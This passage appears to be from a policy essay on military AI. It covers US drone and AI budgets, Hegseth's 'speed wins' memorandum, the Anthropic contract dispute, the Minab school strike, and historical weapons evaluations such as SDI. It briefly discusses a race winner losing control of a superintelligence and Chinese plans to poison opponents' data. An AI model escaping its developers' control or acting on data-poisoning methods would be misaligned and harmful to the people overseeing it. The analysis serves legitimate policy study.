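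A desperate war removes some of these obstacles. Ukraine cut the time to test and approve a drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and one soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". Steckler expects that a total war with a country such as China would remove most American barriers too, but not the shortage of factories and components.

His study probably overstates the delay for AI in general because it is about drones, which are physical machines and, as he acknowledges, one of the hardest cases. Maven spread faster because it needs no new factories.

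### Who would gain?

The writer and investor Charles Ferguson makes the boldest case that AI is already reordering military power. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (June 2026), he argues that power will depend on drone factories, AI and its infrastructure, training data, and the political and organisational ability to use them. He says armies without AI will lose because people cannot coordinate hundreds of thousands of weapons a day or react quickly enough to a mass attack. He thinks AI strongly favours large countries and sees China as the most obvious beneficiary.

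Some of his evidence is weak. His claim that Russian casualties now vastly outnumber Ukrainian ones rests on a private remark by an investor in Ukraine's arms industry. He also blames Russia's failures largely on incompetence and corruption, which would have hurt Russia even in a war without AI. But he regards organisation as perhaps the most important of his four conditions, which brings him closer to the sceptics than his conclusions suggest.

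Scharre (2026) expects almost the opposite outcome. He argues that cheap drones and AI are spreading to small states and armed groups and eroding the American lead. Iran's ability to hit back at American forces supports his argument, though Ferguson replies that the United States suffered because it had failed to modernise. Both may be right about different periods, since cheap drones can help a weak state now and a large one may later build many more of them. But two informed observers of the same wars still disagree on the basic question of whether AI helps the strong or the weak.

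Michael Horowitz, like Scharre, has compared AI to electricity. His broader theory holds that a state gains from a new technology only if it can both pay for it and reorganise its forces to use it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. Horowitz's theory would explain both the Shadow's failure and Ukraine's success with cheap components, but people can use it to explain almost any result afterwards by saying that the loser must have adopted the technology badly.

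Chinese military writers show the same mixture of hope and doubt. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the analyst Elsa Kania, described Chinese officers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET read dozens of Chinese journal articles and found concerns about poor data, weak sensors and networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the results. American officers make many of the same complaints. Chinese forces also have little combat data of their own, because they have not fought a major war since 1979.

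The Chinese army is also preparing for its enemies' AI, reportedly by training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and attack its data centres. This is a sensible hedge in case AI turns out to be powerful, and it is cheaper than matching every American system. It also means that American trials against a passive target will overestimate what AI would do against China.

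### Would the first superintelligence win?

The largest claim is that the first country with superintelligence could dominate all the others. According to the argument, AI that does AI research as well as people do could help to build a better system, which would build a better one still, so a lead of a few months might become an enormous lead in ability. The leader could then remove an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, either by finding its missile submarines or by building a reliable missile defence.

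How much a lead is worth depends on how fast research would go. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. That lead is big but not obviously decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not gain control of the Soviet Union. At a hundred times the normal speed, six months would equal fifty years, and the leader would resemble a modern air force fighting one from the 1970s. AI agents already do much of the coding in AI research, but that is not enough to predict which speed to expect.

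In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. In their later paper with Rendall, they give several reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Spies might steal the leader's advances before they made much difference. New inventions also have to be procured and produced, and factories take time to build however capable their designer is. These objections are strong if the leader's advantage lies in new submarines or missiles, but weaker if it can attack through software, which doesn't have to be manufactured.

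Rendall and colleagues are most concerned that the winner of the race might lose control of the superintelligence it had built. Even if it could win wars, a superintelligence that no government could direct would have no military value to the country that made it.

A claim about AI's military power can do harm even if it is doubtful. Rendall and colleagues note that a government might be quicker to fire in a crisis if it feared, even without justification, that a rival could destroy its nuclear forces. Similarly, fear of German bombers helped Germany at Munich before the bombers could do what Britain expected of them.

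### Better evidence that ages faster

Governments today know far more about drones than interwar airmen knew about bombers. The British Air Staff based its forecasts on a few raids on London, and an airman in 1930 had no current war between large, well-equipped armies to learn from. Ukraine has video of hundreds of thousands of strikes in a single year, and its manufacturers hear from front-line units and change their products within weeks.

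The Australian Army Research Centre finds that other governments are not learning from Ukraine's drone war as fast as the war produces lessons. Those lessons may also not apply to other wars. Experience with short-range drones on a crowded land front is a poor guide to a naval war over Taiwan, where distances are greater and the enemy would attack satellites and data centres.

The technology also changes before the lessons can spread. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models improved even faster. Ability nearly triples in a year at the first rate and grows almost sixfold at the second. A study that takes a year would therefore describe models that serious users had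 already replaced.

Bombers improved more slowly than small drones have. If the RAF had spent a month in 1937 testing whether its crews could find a power station at night, the results would still have been useful in 1941. Jajcay's log was a careful record of what small drones could do in early 2025, but by the summer of 2026 an army that relied on it would have badly underestimated the threat to its supply lines.

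## Are governments overspending on military AI or fielding it too fast?

The evidence that the United States is fielding military AI too fast is stronger than the evidence that it is spending too much. Its government has requested enormous sums but will probably get only a fraction of them, while its orders to field AI faster took effect immediately. China discloses too little for outsiders to judge whether it is doing either.

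### What the administration asked for

The Trump administration asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for the Defense Department, which it calls the Department of War, for the 2027 fiscal year. The department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $58.5 billion of this for AI and the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons, including $46 billion for data centres and other computing equipment. Another $54 billion would go to drones and other autonomous or remotely controlled systems.

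The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would gain the most from the administration's 2027 budget request. This small office took over Replicator, a Biden-era plan to field cheap drones against China. By 2025 Replicator was struggling, without steady funding or a permanent home, according to Defense One (2026). The group received $225.9 million in 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for it for 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

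Nearly all of the group's money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Only $1 billion was in the ordinary budget (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). By November 2026 the reconciliation bill was in trouble. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was still asking for $350 billion "at a minimum" (Rainey, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, 2026), but Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Democrats had just done well in the midterm elections, and the committee's presumed next chair was talking about a $1 trillion cap on defence spending (McDougall, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending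 showdown*, 2026).

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* bill gives the autonomous warfare group an extra $3 billion. That is thirteen times what the group received in 2026, but only about 5 per cent of the request.

The table shows how much the AI share depends on the reconciliation bill.

| | Full 2027 request | Without reconciliation money |
|---|---|---|
| **AI and command networks** | $58.5 billion (4.0%) | At most $12.5 billion (1.1%) |
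| **Autonomous and remotely operated systems** | $54.0 billion (3.7%) | $14.8 billion (1.3%) |
| **Whole defence budget** | $1,450 billion | $1,100 billion |

### Scharre's test, five years on

Scharre argued in 2021 that spending on military AI was too small to count as an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the US defence budget. In a later interview he put the share at about 1 per cent. It would still be roughly that size if the reconciliation bill fails, but four times as high if Congress passes the whole 2027 request. The comparison is loose because the 2020 figure covers only research and development, while the 2027 request includes data centres and communications.

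Wallace's own test, however, is growth in total military spending, and by that measure the United States has changed a good deal since 2021. Its defence budget rose 17 per cent before adjusting for inflation, from $862 billion in 2025 to $1,009 billion in 2026, well above his threshold of 10 per cent. The full 2027 request would add another 44 per cent, while a budget of $1.1 trillion instead would add about 9 per cent.

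China's official budget is growing more slowly. It rose by 7 per cent in 2026, to about $277 billion, a slightly smaller rise than the year before, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). Wallace required abnormal growth on both sides, caused by the rivalry. China's growth is not abnormal, and much of the American increase is not caused by the rivalry. The reconciliation request included $36 billion mostly for barracks and other buildings, and $113 billion for minerals, factories and loans to industry. AI, drones and defences against drones came to $102.5 billion, less than a quarter of the total increase the administration wanted. Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds, but the small size of AI spending is no longer the best argument for it.

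Huntington's observation that new weapons displace old ones also applies here. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the department would consider giving up some of its most sophisticated weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones if the reconciliation bill failed. The United States could then bet heavily on AI without increasing its total budget. If the bet failed, the country would lack the ships and missiles it could have bought instead.

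### Is it too much?

The drone money is the easiest part to justify, because officials had seen cheap drones work in Ukraine before they requested the money. Under the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), only $16.9 billion of the $53.6 billion drone programme would buy unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion would pay for defences against enemy drones, and American forces need those defences whether or not their own drones work well. The rest would cover supply, coordination software and training.

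The danger is buying too many of one design too early. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth told an Army conference in October that the Pentagon would have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and eventually millions. The Army had already announced that it would spend $1 billion over two years on about 340,000 small drones. That is roughly $2,900 each, more than three times the cost of a guided drone in Ukraine. Drone designs become outdated quickly in Ukraine, so an army that fills its warehouses in 2027 could be left with obsolete weapons, as the RAF was in 1940 with its 2,000 Fairey Battle bombers. Factories that can switch designs would stay useful longer, and the Pentagon's request includes money for production capacity.

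The $46 billion for computing is harder to judge. The department argues that it has been buying clusters of chips piecemeal, which is inefficient and too expensive to sustain. That is a good reason to buy computers centrally, but it doesn't show how many the military needs. Computers are less risky than a specialised weapon in one way, since a data centre can be used to plan deliveries if its targeting software disappoints. But AI chips become outdated quickly, so a government unsure how much computing it needs would do better to buy in stages, as Britain did with radar, than to commit $46 billion in one request.

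Private investors have spent far more on AI than armed forces have. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and about $9 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much of what the state spends. The Pentagon's AI strategy relies on the "hundreds of billions" that American companies are investing. Armed forces are less likely to overinvest because companies have paid for most of the research and can recover the cost from civilian customers. For the same reason, Congress could refuse the Pentagon's entire request for AI funding without slowing the progress of AI much.

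### The "AI gap"

Some Americans have claimed for years that China is winning in military AI. In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that China had effectively won already. The best estimates at the time suggested that the two countries were spending about the same amount. CSET calculated from contracts published in 2020 that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* reports that the study's range went up to $2.7 billion, and that earlier studies had put the Pentagon's AI spending at $800 million to $1.3 billion. An analysis in Breaking Defense (2021) also found spending about equal, with both countries in the low billions.

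These figures are very uncertain. Bloomberg Government's figure of $5 billion for American AI research is about four times the top of that range for the Pentagon over roughly the same period, even though the United States publishes its budget in detail. Estimates for China also vary. CSET found that 1.9 per cent of the Chinese military's public contracts in 2020 were related to AI, while the Breaking Defense analysis put the share at more than 5 per cent for the main service branches. Analysts are unlikely to be able to measure a gap with a secretive rival if they cannot agree on what counts as AI in an open budget.

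CSET later found 2,857 Chinese military contracts for AI in 2023 and 2024, spread over 1,560 organisations. China is clearly buying AI widely, but the number of contracts doesn't show how much it spent or whether the products work. Bresnick warns in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that it is hard to establish where either military stands, let alone compare them.

A new study by a Washington defence consultancy has extended the alarm from AI to weapons in general. CBS News covered it in December 2026 in *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The study put China's spending on equipment in 2024 at about $158 billion, some $6 billion more than the Pentagon's, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*. That is a lead of 4 per cent, and nobody can measure Chinese spending that precisely. CSIS's *What Does China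 Really Spend on its Military?* reports the Pentagon's view that China's real military spending is 32 to 63 per cent above its official budget. For the 2025 budget, the difference between the low and high estimates is about $76 billion.

Comparisons of AI models favour the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind. Anyone can test a model that its developer has released, so these comparisons are much better evidence than spending estimates. But they are weak evidence of military strength, because an army with a slightly worse model may use it better. Missy Cummings's warning that prowess in AI is easy to fake matters most for military demonstrations, which are easier to stage because viewers cannot tell from a film of a drone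 swarm, for example, how many people were steering it.

Each side seems to be reacting to the other. Chinese military universities have published work on defeating particular American drone swarm projects, according to the Breaking Defense analysis. American researchers, in turn, cite Chinese progress. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* treats China's quick prototyping as a reason for the United States to reform how it buys weapons. That inference is sensible if the prototypes work, but a request for a prototype shows only what an army wants.

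### "Speed wins"

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He also told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the term or give evidence that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

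He ordered the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a primary criterion when buying models. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracts, hiring and data sharing, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and also oversees the projects meant to demonstrate the new pace, which gives him an obvious reason to see tests as barriers.

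The memorandum states the motive in the definition of reckless deployment, fear of falling behind, almost word for word. Whether the deployment is reckless still depends on what the models are used for. A clerk who uses a month-old model to summarise reports can check the summary, so withholding the model for a year of trials would be silly. But thirty days is much too short to learn how a new model behaves in a targeting system when an enemy is feeding it false data. Hegseth wanted rapid updates "across all echelons" and did not set a longer period for the dangerous uses.

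The board cannot waive the legal requirement for independent operational testing of major weapons before full production. But the Pentagon's main rules on testing autonomous weapons have come from a policy directive since 2012, so the board could in principle waive many of them. Armed forces also buy a lot of AI as commercial software, which the laws on major weapons were not written to cover.

Under another order, the department's cost assessment office will review the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. This may harm the evidence about AI more than it harms safety, because commanders will add AI to almost every exercise and the armed forces will lose the comparison they most need, between units that have AI and similar units that don't. Hegseth also wants funding decisions to rest mainly on measures of use and "mission impact". Use is easy to count, and units that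 know their budgets depend on it will report a lot of it. The Army stood by its Shadow drones for years even though its incentives to do so were weaker.

In the Pentagon's defence, the memorandum calls for continuous field experiments, with feedback "within days not years", and for better simulations. Both are forms of testing, and for software they can find more faults than a single large trial. Army leaders have since said they are giving companies more access to test ranges. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 named "assurance" and "accountability" among its four aims, along with faster adoption. Newer models are also sometimes more reliable than the ones they replace, in which case delay is riskier. But someone independent has to check that a new model is better, and the Pentagon has fewer people to do this than it used to.

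In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons and reports to Congress, to 46 people, about half its previous size. He also ended its use of contractors, and expected to save about $300 million a year, or about half of one per cent of the $58.5 billion requested for AI. The armed services still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, and Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust them to judge their own programmes.

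### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memorandum also required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude model the military was already using on classified networks, wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to do either, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. At the end of February 2026 Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company, but the order did not stand.

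Both sides had a point. A government cannot let a company decide in the middle of a war which lawful orders to carry out. But Anthropic objected partly on technical grounds, arguing that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. A careful buyer would want such a warning from a manufacturer. If suppliers learn that they can lose the rest of their military business by giving one, some will keep quiet about defects. The contractor order was therefore a worse idea than the contract clause, because the government used it to punish the supplier instead of buying from another one.

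### Maven and the school at Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Armed forces prepare many targets long before a war, so officers may have had more time than that to examine each one.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any,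 Claude had played in the strike.

Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether it displayed old information that people had entered, or whether an officer would have caught the mistake with more time. Outdated intelligence can kill people even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because officers had identified the wrong building and their databases did not show the embassy's real address. If the officials are right that warnings were ignored, human failures also contributed to the strike at Minab.

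AI could still have contributed even if it made no error itself. A system that finds targets faster gives the same staff more to check, and people who have seen it succeed many times may check less carefully. The phrase "over-reliance on AI" would fit this, but anonymous officials may also prefer to blame a machine. The strike is weak evidence about the January memorandum in particular, because Maven dates from 2017 and the war began only seven weeks after Hegseth signed his orders. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing what the system displayed, when the information was last updated and who reviewed it.

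### The case that America is too slow

Many people who follow American defence think the real problem is delay. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticises the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology and its slow, incomplete use of lessons from modern battlefields. Replicator supports this criticism, because it still had no secure budget after two years of effort and publicity.

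The orders to hurry also came with little money. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, notes that an emergency budget request of $87.6 billion in June included no dedicated funds for the AI software that the White House had just told agencies to adopt. The military pays for most such software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and the Iran war had drained them. Newer defence technology companies receive less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's contract spending. Lackey discloses that his company sells AI planning software to the military, but the budget figures do not depend on his opinion.

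Buying equipment too slowly can get soldiers killed. In February 2005 US Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 armoured trucks designed to survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make the trucks its top purchase until May 2007, after bombs had killed many more soldiers in lighter vehicles. Economists later disputed how much safer the heaviest trucks were than cheaper armoured ones, but few people would defend the two-year wait. Similar delays in buying defences against drones could be just as deadly now.

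This is a strong argument for buying proven equipment quickly, but a much weaker one for deploying a new AI model before anyone knows its faults. South Africa had used similar trucks for decades, so the Marines knew roughly what they were asking for. The two complaints about the Pentagon are compatible, because it can take years to buy a drone that already works in Ukraine and a month to install a model that nobody has tested in combat. Purchasing rules cause most of the delays in buying, and cutting the test office won't fix those rules.

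### What explains the hurry?

Hegseth expressed very little uncertainty about AI's value, so uncertainty does not seem to have been his main motive. He wrote that AI "will re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", and Douhet was about as confident about bombers. Hegseth may well be right, but in the model of a race for a prize that might be worthless, confidence in the prize's value leads states to cut corners.

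Rivalry explains more. The memorandum is full of the language of racing, and the United States was already trying to counter China with cheap drones under President Biden, when Replicator began. Yet China does not appear in the unclassified text, and Hegseth claimed that the United States was already ahead. In the models, a state with a comfortable lead can be careful and still stay ahead. Hegseth may have thought the lead was fragile, but he did not argue this, and Chinese military spending was not accelerating.

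Domestic politics best explains the size of the request and the tone of the orders. President Trump chose the total first, announcing on 7 January 2026, two days before Hegseth signed the memorandum, that the 2027 military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, as quoted in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026). Officials then had about $500 billion more to allocate, which helps explain how a small office's budget could grow more than two hundredfold in a year. The memorandum's paragraph on "any lawful use" also attacks diversity programmes and "ideological tuning" in AI models, neither of which concerns China. The prospects for the drone money also changed with an American election rather than with news about Chinese weapons.

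Uncertainty still matters because it makes the case for haste hard to refute. In January 2026 nobody, including Hegseth, could prove whether a few more months of testing would save more lives than the delay would lose. Independent testers could have reduced that uncertainty for particular systems, but Hegseth had already cut their office in half.

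## Has evaluating weapons together ever slowed a race?

Rival states have almost never jointly tested what a weapon would do in war. They came closest in the 1980s, when American and Soviet scientists compared calculations on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American plan for a missile shield. Those calculations probably made it easier for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to accept missile cuts without first getting limits on the shield. Governments have cooperated more on the narrower question of whether they could catch each other breaking a treaty, but they have sometimes agreed on an answer before they had enough data.

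### Bombs against battleships

In June and July 1921 the US Army and Navy bombed captured German warships off Virginia. The two services were competing for money rather than territory, but each had as much at stake in the result as a rival state would. Billy Mitchell, who commanded the Army's aircraft, wanted to show that aircraft had made battleships obsolete and should belong to a separate air force. The Navy wanted to keep its own aircraft. In minutes included in the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921), a Navy captain explained that the main aim was to learn what explosives did to ships, not to try out tactics. Johnson, who had commanded the fleet's aircraft in the trials, recalled in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* that Mitchell wanted to sink the ships as fast as possible.

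The main target, the battleship Ostfriesland, lay at anchor with no crew to repair damage or fire back. According to *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), aircraft dropped 64 bombs on it over two days and scored 16 hits, none of which pierced the armoured deck. Seven 2,000-pound bombs all missed the ship, but three of them exploded in the water close enough to damage the hull badly and sink it.

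In a more realistic exercise, aircraft had to find an old American battleship, the Iowa, steaming slowly on a zigzag course. They dropped 80 dummy bombs and hit it twice. Johnson pointed out that 15 of the bombs would have hit a ship as large as the Ostfriesland. That is 19 per cent, not far below the 25 per cent that hit the anchored ship, although the aircraft bombed from twice the height.

Each service described the result as confirming what it already believed. General Menoher of the Army Air Service said the real lesson was that a bomb from an aircraft could sink a battleship. Naval officers replied that in a real war the Ostfriesland would have survived "practically uninjured", according to Press' *Bombs and Battleships* (1921). Both claims fit the evidence, because nobody had bombed a ship that could defend itself. The planners had also rejected Mitchell's suggestion to attack with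 live torpedoes, the main weapon Japanese aircraft used to sink two large British warships at sea in December 1941.

The United States soon stopped building battleships because of the Washington naval treaty of 1922, not because of the trials. Two weeks before the Ostfriesland sank, it had already begun sounding out the other naval powers about a conference. Johnson thought the trials stimulated the development of better bombs, aircraft and battleships, so if they affected the race at all, they probably sped it up.

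### Experts in Geneva and spectators at Bikini

The League of Nations asked experts about chemical and bacteriological war without testing anything. It had first considered asking scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas, but nobody could suggest how to persuade them. In 1922 Lord Cecil proposed a report on what such weapons would do that left out how to make them, an early attempt to inform the public without helping anyone build them.

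A League committee wrote to thirteen scientists. Eight replied, four chemists and four bacteriologists, including one from Germany, which was not yet a member. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), they thought chemists were unlikely to discover gases that harmed the body in new ways. They struggled to see a military use for germs, since an army could not control where an epidemic spread or when it ended. But they knew of no way to protect civilians from gas, and they warned that a country with a large chemical industry could secretly prepare a surprise attack.

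The experts' report probably alarmed more people than it calmed. Time's *Science* called it "well calculated to arouse the fears" of Europe's crowded nations. The League never officially released the full text, and Zanders knows of no government that published it, so few people can have read the reassuring parts. In 1925, diplomats used its findings when they tried to restrict trade in war gases but not in industrial chemicals. They failed because the same chemicals were used for both. Instead, they agreed to the Geneva Protocol's ban on use, taking most of the wording from an earlier treaty.

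In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs among more than ninety old warships at Bikini Atoll. According to the National Security Archive (2016), the United States invited two observers from each of the other countries, including the Soviet Union, on the United Nations commission discussing international control of atomic energy. The observers watched from a safe distance, and the Americans kept the detailed results secret.

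The first bomb at Bikini missed its aiming point, and the Soviet observer Simon Alexandrov shrugged and said, "Not so much" (Time's *Army & Navy*). He told an American scientist that the test was meant "to frighten the Soviets" but that they were not afraid. The other Soviet observer, the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, wrote a 110-page report, which the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, summarised for Stalin. Wellerstein (2016), in *Operation Crossroads at 70*, found in Russian documents that Meshcheryakov later worked on plans for the first Soviet atomic test, and that his time at Bikini counted as a qualification.

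The American board that evaluated the tests called for superiority in atomic weapons and wanted Congress to let the president attack countries that were about to acquire them. These proposals were so sensitive that the government kept the report secret until 1975. The foreign observers had no part in designing the tests and could not check the measurements, so for them Bikini was closer to a display of military power than to a shared evaluation. Alexandrov said the Soviet Union would probably invite foreigners to its own first test, but the Soviets held that test in secret in 1949.

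### Could lasers stop missiles?

President Reagan announced the plan for a missile shield in March 1983. Much of the debate concerned lasers and particle beams, which would have to destroy missiles from thousands of kilometres away during the few minutes when their engines were burning. Part of the difficulty is simple optics. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and the narrowest spot it can make has a width of about

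2.4 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the mirror

An infrared laser with a wavelength of 2.7 millionths of a metre, focused by a mirror 10 metres wide, makes a spot about 2 metres wide at a missile 3,000 kilometres away. With a 1-metre mirror, the spot is ten times as wide, which spreads the same energy over a hundred times the area. Physicists in Moscow and Washington would get the same answer, and neither side had to reveal a secret to do the calculation.

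In November 1983 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, decided to study these weapons. Its *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* explains that scientists had disagreed sharply about Reagan's plan. Seventeen members worked on the study for 18 months, with access to secret data, and the society released the 424-page report on 23 April 1987. According to The Scientist's *APS*, they found that the technologies would have to improve by factors of 100 to a million or more to perform acceptably. They also concluded that, even in the best circumstances, governments would need at least ten years of intensive research before they could make an informed decision about whether the weapons would work and survive an attack.

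The physicists left open whether the shield was possible and estimated how long it would take to find out. A government needs that estimate when deciding whether to wait.

Supporters of SDI rejected the study. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* objected that the study dealt only with beam weapons and did not justify its estimate of ten years. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, published a 70-page reply within weeks and debated the study's two chairmen in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). The objection about beam weapons was fair, because SDI also included interceptors that would destroy missiles by crashing into them, and that September the Pentagon chose to develop those first. The study may have helped to discredit lasers, but it did not stop the programme.

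### What Soviet scientists concluded

Soviet experts had already reached a similar judgement on their own. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. They show that soon after Reagan's speech, a secret commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had itself tried to build lasers that could destroy warheads, and had ended one large programme in 1978 after they proved too weak.

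Velikhov also led a public group, the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which worked closely with American scientists. Drafts of its report were circulating in Moscow in 1983, and its studies became well known in both countries. The committee had a reason to call the shield useless, since the Soviet government was campaigning against it. But Podvig thinks the secret commission, which had no public to persuade, almost certainly reached much the same conclusions.

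Soviet leaders had a sound technical judgement, but the defence industry still proposed a matching programme and the government approved it. In July 1985 it authorised two large packages of research on missile defences and space weapons, so that it could build a shield by 1995 if it needed one. Podvig found that most of the projects were older than SDI, and that the industry used the American programme to get more money for them. The expert reports even helped the industry, because they recommended further research on beam weapons.

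The cheaper answer was to get missiles through the shield. Soviet engineers could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, spin the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, or add decoys. They also studied fitting their largest missile with eight second stages, so that it would split into eight targets while still firing its engines. Other projects were for weapons that would attack the satellites the shield depended on. Podvig reports that most of these measures used proven technology and were relatively inexpensive.

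At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union offered deep cuts in missiles, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit his planned missile shield. Two days after the summit, the Soviet leadership ordered faster work on countermeasures. The military and the defence industry presented detailed plans the following July, but they never carried out most of them because the plans were meant for use if arms control failed.

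### Why did Gorbachev untie the package?

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles that did not depend on limits to SDI. He and Reagan signed it that December. The Soviet Union formally continued to tie cuts in long-range missiles to limits on SDI until 1989, although Podvig thinks it had effectively dropped the issue by the December summit.

Historians disagree about how much the scientists contributed to this. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives a good deal of credit to contacts between Soviet and Western scientists. Two weeks before the decision, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, told a conference in Moscow that SDI was a "Maginot line in space" and that the Soviet Union should stop making other agreements depend on it.

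Others believe SDI pushed the Soviet Union into concessions because the Soviets could not afford to compete. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, holds the milder view that SDI played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig found little support for the stronger view in Kataev's papers. Most of the Soviet response never got beyond paper research, so it cannot have strained the economy much. Soviet leaders also did not seriously discuss moving military resources to civilian uses until about 1988. Podvig concludes that SDI delayed arms control by strengthening the people in Moscow who wanted to continue the arms race.

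The order of events limits what we can credit to any one evaluation. The American physicists published their study eight weeks after Gorbachev's offer, so the study could not have caused the offer. The detailed countermeasure plans came later still, although work on some of the projects had begun by 1984. But the scientists' general conclusion that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield was available before the offer. Gorbachev also had a strong separate reason to want the agreement, because it would remove American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

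The clearest effect was on the Soviet Union's own weapons. In February 1987 officials cancelled experiments with targets and lasers on Skif-DM, a large test spacecraft, because they did not want it to look like a weapon during negotiations. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May, and by September work on its successor had stopped. Podvig found no sign that research on beam weapons in space continued after 1987.

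The Soviet Union kept working on missiles that could defeat a shield. Its engineers flew a gliding warhead in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to a later American missile defence plan. The evaluation therefore helped to end a race to build shields, but it also directed Soviet money towards better ways of getting through them.

### Counting earthquakes

In July 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to decide whether they could detect secret nuclear tests. President Eisenhower wanted experts to agree on this before diplomats negotiated a ban. Khrushchev objected that experts could not settle a political question, but he gave way, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The scientists agreed fairly easily about detecting explosions in the air and the sea. Agreeing about underground explosions was much harder, because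 the scientists had data from only one, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT.

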